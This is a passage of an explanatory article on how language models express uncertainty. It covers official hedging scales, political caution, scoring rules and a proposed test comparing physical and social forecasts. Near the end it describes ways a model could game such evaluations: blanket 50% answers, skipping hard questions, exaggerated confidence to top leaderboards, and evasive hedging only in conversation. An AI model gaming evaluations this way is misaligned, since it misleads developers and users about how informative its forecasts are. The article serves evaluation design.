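*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a way to adjust the hedges in finished answers without retraining the model. Its results depend on the confidence signal that guides the edits, and the most robust signal tested came from repeated answers to the same question. For forecasts, developers would do better to start from a stated probability they have checked against outcomes, then choose words to fit it.

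### Two official scales

Some official bodies define their hedging words in advance and report the strength of the evidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, does this for a largely physical subject, and US intelligence agencies do it for mostly social subjects under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

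| Term (IPCC / ICD 203) | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

IPCC authors rate the strength of the evidence on a confidence scale from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees. ICD 203 requires analysts to explain the basis of their confidence. It also forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

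The IPCC's scale and ICD 203 both separate the likelihood of an event from the confidence level, which describes the evidence behind the forecast. A weather forecast on the IPCC's scale could read: "Tomorrow's high in Chicago is likely to be between 1 and 5 °C (high confidence)." An election forecast that followed ICD 203 could read: "The candidate who leads the polls is likely to win. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on two polls by the same firm."

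If a model used the intelligence analysts' scale for social predictions and the climate scientists' scale for physical ones, it would describe the same odds in different words. A 60% chance is "likely" on the first scale but "about as likely as not" on the second. A user who asked about both an election and rain could easily conclude that the predicted election result was more likely than the rain. The case for using one probability scale on every subject therefore applies to hedging words too.

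Readers often miss the official meanings even when a scale is available. Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. Without a guide, people's readings matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after each term raised this to 66%, but a link to the table or a pop-up note helped little. Petridis and colleagues note that readers in this study did worse on negative terms such as "unlikely". Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested IPCC sentences in 24 countries. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers beside the words also helped.

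These tests concern the likelihood terms. The confidence levels may also be misread. Students in Ülkümen and colleagues' study preferred "sure" for events they thought probable, so some readers could take "low confidence" to mean that the event is unlikely. Naming the evidence, such as two polls by one firm, makes that mistake less likely than giving the label alone.

### Caution about politics

A model may also hedge on elections because its developer wants it to be careful about politics. In 2024, Google restricted which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to take an objective point of view by default and to present the significant views on contested topics fairly.

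Even-handedness of this kind is mainly about opinions. Saying that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning is no more an endorsement than forecasting rain is. But a model trained to avoid taking sides may extend the habit to forecasts, and tests of political bias would not necessarily reveal it. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025), for instance, compared models' responses to matching requests from opposite political sides, and a model that said every race was too close to call would treat both sides identically.

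Social pressure can change how models hedge. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six models in different roles. In a neutral setting, most models either didn't indicate their confidence or did so only in words or only in numbers. When they played a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty and often used both. Since the questions were the same, the role alone caused the extra hedging. A political topic might have a similar effect, though these questions were not about politics.

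Some evidence suggests that political caution does not determine the probabilities models give. On Nel's Kalshi election questions, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better than it would have by answering 50% every time, so it evidently rated some outcomes as unlikely. But the prompt required a number, and a user who just asks who will win may get a more evasive answer.

As of early December 2026, no published test of chatbots around the November midterms appears to separate caution about politics from real doubt about the result. Safe seats would be the best place to look, because a close race cannot explain why a chatbot refuses to name a favourite in a seat that one party wins 98% of the time. Researchers could ask a chatbot about such a seat and about a football match with equally lopsided odds, and request a probability for each. If the chatbot gave the same probability for both but hedged its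 wording only on the election, the likely cause would be political caution. If it hedged on both, it would be hedging too much in general.

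## How to score hedging without rewarding vagueness

Developers use test scores to choose models and training methods, so models tend to acquire whatever habits the tests reward. Penalising doubt encourages bluffing, while rewarding caution for its own sake encourages models to hedge every answer alike. A good test rewards a model for stating an eclipse date plainly and for giving a candidate in a close election a 60% chance of winning.

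### What common tests reward

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, so "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and guessing can only raise the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, yet its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

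The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. For GPT-5, their figures imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of the total, while accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject that change. Most developers would see little besides accuracy, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* give no credit for declining, and the tenth gives only partial credit.

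Accuracy also ignores a forecast's probability. A model that names the favourite in 60–40 races is right 60% of the time, whether it says "probably" or "certainly". Overall calibration takes the probability into account, but a model can be calibrated overall while giving every question the same probability, as in the earlier example of 80% for both eclipses and elections.

Many developers rely on graders instead, such as reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer and whose scores guide a chatbot's training. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether such graders favor vague answers. They took 100 questions, mostly about language-processing research, and had a model rewrite the answers to make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Reward models and chatbots acting as graders both chose the vague version more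 often than people did. In these comparisons, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges more than half the time.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier study, found that reward models and human annotators both marked down words that weaken a claim, which seems to be the opposite bias. But an answer can be vague without containing any words of doubt. "Turnout, the economy and late events could all affect this race" contains no "probably", and no election result could prove it wrong. A chatbot trained on scores from graders with both biases might well learn to write sentences like that.

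Better graders would help, but the bias is hard to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which the vague or padded answer was marked as worse. The models' average disagreement with people across five biases fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) also found that expressions of certainty and doubt easily skew the judgments of models that grade answers. None of these studies used forecasts, which researchers can score once the outcome is known, without a grader's opinion.

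### Scores for each kind of question

The Brier score penalises a vague answer more the further it is from the true chance. Answering 50% when the true chance is 60% raises the expected score by 0.1² = 0.01. Answering 50% about a safe seat that the usual party wins 98% of the time raises it by 0.48², or about 0.23. A model that hedges on every question therefore loses little on a test made up of close races. To detect this hedging, researchers have to include questions with predictable answers, which prediction markets rarely offer.

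Researchers should report calibration and resolution separately for physical and social predictions. Raw scores from different subjects aren't comparable. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this problem arises even within weather forecasting, because predictability varies by place and season.

Measuring a model's skill against a reference forecast for the same questions avoids rewarding vagueness. If the reference is simple, the comparison shows whether the model's forecast reflects anything specific to the case. An expert reference shows how much better the forecast could have been.

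| Question | Simple reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse date | None needed | Almanac |
| Tomorrow's high | Past highs for that date (climatology) | Official forecast |
| Election winner | How often the party has won the seat | Polls, converted to a probability using past races |

For eclipse dates, the share of correct answers and the confidence attached to the wrong ones say most of what matters.

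Skill scores can reward dishonest forecasts in small samples. Suppose a town has rain on 20% of days, and a researcher computes a separate skill score for each day. The reference forecast scores 0.64 on a rainy day and 0.04 on a dry one. The skill score divides the forecaster's error by these numbers, so the same error counts 16 times as much on a dry day as on a rainy one. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% would get the best expected skill by reporting about 6%. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the advantage of this hedging disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows. Researchers should therefore compute one skill score over a large set of forecasts instead of averaging the scores from many small sets.

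Subtracting the reference's Brier score avoids the problem, because the model's answers can't change the reference's score. Score differences are also more precise when calculated question by question. Li and colleagues give 95% intervals of 0.173 to 0.193 for Claude Opus 4.1's Brier score and 0.181 to 0.203 for Opus 4.6's. These intervals overlap, but when the researchers compared the models on each question, Opus 4.1 was better by 0.009 on average, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.017.

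### Why market prices are a poor target

For elections, a market price is often the most convenient expert reference. But in Le's data, political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50%. A price of 70 cents a week ahead corresponded to a true chance of about 83%. A developer who trained a model to match such prices would teach it the traders' excess caution along with their knowledge. Training on outcomes would not have this effect. If the true chance is 83%, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.158 for saying 70% and 0.141 for saying 83%.

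Using a miscalibrated price as the baseline can also make a model look more skilled than it is. A model that only changed every such 70% to 83% would have a skill of 1 − 0.141/0.158, or about 0.11, without any information the traders lacked. Researchers can correct the prices first, using older contracts of the same type and lead time. They shouldn't use a correction from another subject, since Le's statistical model performed poorly when he used it to predict slopes for a subject he had left out.

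### Scoring a range

A model predicting a temperature or a vote share should give a range. The usual check is coverage, meaning that 90% ranges should contain nine in ten outcomes. Coverage alone is easy to game. *QuantSightBench* (2026) points out that a model that always gives a range from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage.

The interval score, which goes back at least to the statistician Robert Winkler in 1972, charges for width as well:

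score = (U − L) + (2/α) × miss

L and U are the ends of the range, and the miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end, or zero if the outcome is inside the range. For a 90% range, α is 0.10, so the score is the width plus 20 times any miss. A lower score is better. If a candidate gets 52% of the vote, four possible ranges score as follows.

| 90% range | Width | Miss | Interval score |
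|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 48 to 54 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 49 to 51 | 2 | 1 | 22 |

The factor of 20 makes an honest range the best one to report. Raising the top of the range by a small amount always adds that amount to the penalty, but removes 20 times as much if the result is higher still. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a result above the top is more than one in 20. The same holds at the bottom, so the best range leaves out 5% of the probability at each end and contains the middle 90%. Gneiting and Raftery cite two meteorologists who had used an equivalent score and found no obvious way to game it, and the proof that the score is proper explains why.

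Suppose a model's uncertainty about a vote share follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points. A 90% range that matches this uncertainty extends about five points either side of the centre and has an expected score of 12.4, where lower is better. Doubling the width raises the expected score to about 19.8, and halving the width raises it to about 18.8, so the score penalises vagueness and false precision about equally.

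Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of setting 95% ranges for a simulated series whose uncertainty changes from step to step. They made 100,000 forecasts with each.

| How the range is set | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the current uncertainty | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same range every time | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Shrinks to a point when uncertainty is greatest | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

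Coverage doesn't distinguish these methods, and average width favours the last one, which gives its narrowest ranges for the most uncertain predictions. The interval score ranks them correctly. It puts the fixed range, the numerical version of blanket vagueness, last by a wide margin.

Overall coverage can hide differences between subjects. If a model's 90% ranges contain every temperature but only 80% of vote shares, its coverage on an even mix of the two is still 90%. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) offers a more sensitive check. It splits the interval score into parts, much as the Murphy decomposition splits the Brier score, to test whether ranges are calibrated under particular conditions and not just on average.

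Interval scores also depend on units, so a question about millions of votes would outweigh one about degrees. *QuantSightBench* and *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) both avoid this by taking logarithms first, so that a range from 100 to 200 counts as just as wide as one from 1,000 to 2,000. Logarithms don't work for temperatures in Celsius, which can be zero or negative. For those, researchers can divide the model's average interval score by the average score of a range based on past temperatures for the same dates.

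### When declining should cost nothing

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues proposes a rule for questions a model may decline. The prompt states a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence c in its answer expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2 at one point, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% sure of an eclipse date expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points for answering, so it should answer. At 60% confidence it expects −0.6 and should decline.

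*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a test in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were given SimpleQA questions and told the penalty for a wrong answer. They declined more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

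The threshold rule suits eclipse dates better than elections. If a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, any threshold above 60% favours declining to answer, even though the forecast would be useful. With a threshold above 74%, the rule also treats a model that is 74% confident the same as one that has no idea. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, wrong and declined is too simple, and that hedging can convey more.

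Averaging the rule over all thresholds repairs it. The 2026 paper uses an equivalent version in which a right answer earns 1, declining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. A model with confidence c answers at every threshold below c and declines at the rest. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average score is

(1 + share correct − Brier score) / 2

where the Brier score compares c with whether the answer was right. For a favourite with a 60% chance, declining at every threshold earns 0.50, naming the favourite with 100% confidence earns 0.60 on average, and naming it with 60% confidence earns 0.68. Silence is now the worst of the three.

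Developers can train on nearly the same quantity. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) combined a reward for correct answers with a Brier score for the model's stated confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and improved both accuracy and calibration. Asking the model once for a numerical confidence also takes fewer queries than asking the same question at many thresholds, and is probably more reliable, given how poorly the four models tested on SimpleQA adjusted to the stated penalties.

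### Answers that are true but say little

A model can also hedge by being less specific. It might answer that the next total solar eclipse is "in August 2027" when it is uncertain of the day. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a method for doing this. The method samples many answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and starts with the most common group. It then widens the answer to include other groups, nearest first, until the claim is likely enough to be true. If a model mostly dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019 or 2016, the method adds 2019 before 2016.

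Making a claim more general can be a useful way to hedge, but the score needs to penalise lost detail. Jiang and colleagues used a measure of correctness that does not penalise generality, since they aimed to control how often claims are true. Under such a measure, the election forecast "one of the candidates will win" would get a perfect score. With their method, a seven-billion-parameter model was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions, but this does not necessarily mean that the smaller model had more knowledge.

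For dates and quantities, the interval score penalizes wide ranges. For a choice among several outcomes, researchers can turn a broad claim into probabilities and use the logarithmic score, where lower is better. In a race with five candidates, "someone will win" gives each candidate 20%, for a score of −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If a model is 90% sure that the winner will be A or B, each of them gets 45%, and the score is 0.80 if A wins. A model that gives A 60% scores 0.51 for the same result. In a two-candidate race, naming both candidates is uninformative, so the model has to express its uncertainty as a probability.

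### Scoring words

Most users get uncertainty in words rather than numbers, and the simplest way to score those words is to look up their probabilities in a fixed table, such as the scale intelligence analysts use. The scores are misleading if the model doesn't use the words to mean those probabilities. Liu and Cohan found that a hedge's meaning shifts from task to task and that a model's average confidence is similar across its different hedges. A table that puts "likely" far above "possible" may therefore credit the model with distinctions it isn't making.

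Another approach is to estimate what each hedge means from the model's own record. If 70% of the events that a model called "likely" happened, "likely" counts as 70%. The estimates must come from a different set of forecasts than the one being scored, or the model will look perfectly calibrated whatever it says. A model that calls everything "uncertain" gains nothing, because "uncertain" then counts as the base rate. But the method assumes that users know what probability each hedge stands for when that model uses it.

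Researchers could measure what users learn by showing the answers to readers, asking each reader for a probability and scoring those probabilities against the outcomes. This method penalises ambiguity. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and half the readers take the model's hedge to mean 40% while half take it to mean 80%. Their average is right, but their expected Brier score is 0.28, which is 0.24 plus the variance of their readings, 0.04. If they had ignored the model and said 50%, they would have had a better score of 0.25.

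Readers also bring their own knowledge. They may give the favorite in a safe seat a 98% chance of winning even after reading an evasive answer, and the model would get credit for it. Adding a control group that sees only the question solves this, because the model can then be scored on how much better its readers do than that group. Developers can use a similar idea in training. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Band and colleagues that trains models to word uncertainty in ways that support people's decisions.

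### A matched test of physical and social questions

These scores measure how well a model hedges on each subject, but not whether the subject itself changes the model's confidence. To test this, researchers could pair physical and social questions that have equal odds, though this is a proposal, not a published experiment.

Each pair would contain a physical and a social question with the same reference probability and the same time until the outcome. For example, "Will it rain tomorrow?", when a well-calibrated official forecast gives a 70% chance, could go with "Will the favourite win tomorrow's football match?", when similar favourites have won 70% of the time. Both prompts would ask for the probability of "yes" in the same words, to avoid the ambiguity that spoiled some of the Kalshi results. In half the pairs, "yes" should be the less likely outcome, so that a general bias towards "yes"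 isn't mistaken for confidence.

The researchers would then fit one regression to all the outcomes:

logit P(yes) = a + b · logit(p) + S × (c + d · logit(p))

Here p is the model's stated probability, and S is 1 for social questions and 0 for physical ones. The recalibration slope is b for physical questions and b + d for social ones. If d is zero, the model hedges equally well or badly on both. If d is positive, its social forecasts are too close to 50% compared with its physical ones.

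Suppose a model states the reference probability on physical questions, which gives it a slope of 1, but has a slope of 1.5 on social questions. Its answers would look like this:

| Reference probability | Stated, physical | Stated, social |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 57% |
| 70% | 70% | 64% |
| 80% | 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The score should use the outcomes, not just compare the last two columns, because a model may have less information about one of the subjects. If the polls make a candidate a 90% favourite, a model that hasn't seen them should give a probability below 90%. A model that allows correctly for missing information still has a slope of 1, because its forecasts come true as often as its probabilities imply. The slope therefore separates justified caution from excess caution, which comparing stated probabilities can't do.

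A direct comparison works if the prompt contains all the relevant evidence. Researchers could supply weather-model runs for the rain question and past results for the football question, after checking that each supports a probability of 70%. Any consistent gap between the two answers would then come from the subject or from how the model handles that type of evidence. To help separate these two causes, researchers could use the same table of numbers in two prompts and change only the labels, so that it describes rainfall at two weather stations in one and votes for two parties in the other.

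The reference probabilities must be accurate. If researchers paired a 70% rain forecast with a 70-cent political contract of the kind Le studied, the true probability would be 70% for rain but 83% for the political event. A model that gave exactly those probabilities would seem 13 points too confident about politics if its two answers were compared directly.

The test also needs several kinds of physical question, such as rain, temperature and earthquakes, and several kinds of social question, such as elections, sport and prices. A single pooled slope can hide large differences within a group. In Le's data, political contracts had a slope of 0.93 one to three hours before closing, which looks close to perfect. But contracts on the Trump administration had a slope of 1.08, those on the Electoral College 1.81, and a small group on the Biden administration −0.14. Researchers should check that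 slopes differ more between physical and social questions than within each group before attributing a difference to the subject.

### Numbers, rare events and late results

The slope comparison needs many questions. If the outcomes are independent and the reference probabilities are spread evenly from 10% to 90%, researchers would need about 500 questions on each subject to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a slope of 1.5 from a slope of 1 at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish a slope of 1.3 from a slope of 1, they would need about 1,100 on each.

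Outcomes are often not independent, though. If m questions share an event and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 500 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 167. Several temperature ranges for one city form such a group, and so do House races in a year when the polls all miss in the same direction. Researchers can collect 500 nearly independent rain forecasts in a few weeks by using distant cities, but elections would take years.

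The direct comparison needs far less data because it doesn't depend on chance outcomes. In the table above, the model's social answers are about seven points lower on average. If the gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 40 pairs would be enough to detect that average difference. It makes sense to run the direct comparison first and save the slope test for subjects with plenty of outcomes.

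Rare events are hard to score by any method. If a model gives 5% to events that really have a 1% chance, its expected Brier score rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0115. The logarithmic score is more sensitive and rises from 0.056 to 0.081, but it becomes infinite if a model ever gives 0% to something that happens. Also, 500 such questions would produce only about five events. To evaluate forecasts of upsets in safe seats or earthquakes in a given month, researchers will mostly have to compare the stated probabilities with long-run frequencies.

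Questions that resolve late can make a model's calibration appear to differ between subjects when it doesn't. Suppose 100 questions ask whether various governments will fall within a year, and 40 of the governments do, at evenly spaced times. After six months, 20 questions have resolved yes and none has resolved no, because a government that has survived so far could still fall. Scoring only the resolved questions at that point would make a correct forecast of 40% look much too low. Questions about tomorrow's rain don't have this problem. Researchers should therefore wait until every question in a batch has reached its deadline before scoring any of them.

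Disputed outcomes cause a similar distortion. Whether a candidate has "conceded" is more open to dispute than a thermometer reading. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, events that a model correctly puts at 95% will seem to happen only 90.5% of the time, and the model will look overconfident. When Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every supposed error on a set of trivia questions, one model's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. The answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, for example, but the model had correctly said eight.

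### How a model could game the test

A model could pass the matched test by being equally uninformative on both subjects. If it answered 50% to every question, the direct comparison would find no gap, and the slopes would be impossible to estimate. The test is meaningful only alongside a measure of resolution or of the Brier score's improvement on a simple reference. A model with search turned on could also copy the official forecast and the betting odds, and the test would then measure the hedging in those sources.

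A model can also improve its score by skipping hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no usable probability on about a quarter of the later Polymarket questions, though probably not by design. Li and colleagues compared models only on questions that both had answered, because the missing answers weren't a random sample. In a test that developers might train against, it is better to count each missing answer as 50%. The penalty is then small for a close race and large for a safe seat, where not answering is hardest to justify.

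Proper scoring rules also stop protecting against exaggerated confidence when only first place matters. A forecaster who wants to top a leaderboard and doesn't mind a bad average may do best by raising a few 60% forecasts to 100% and hoping they come true. Publishing score differences with margins of error, instead of ranks, weakens that incentive.

Scoring can most easily miss a model that gives matching probabilities when asked for numbers but hedges on politics in ordinary conversation. To catch this, researchers should ask each question again in a separate conversation, without requesting a probability, and have readers estimate the chance from the reply. If the model gave rain and a football match the same probability, but readers estimate 70% for the rain and 55% for the match, the model is still treating the subjects differently.
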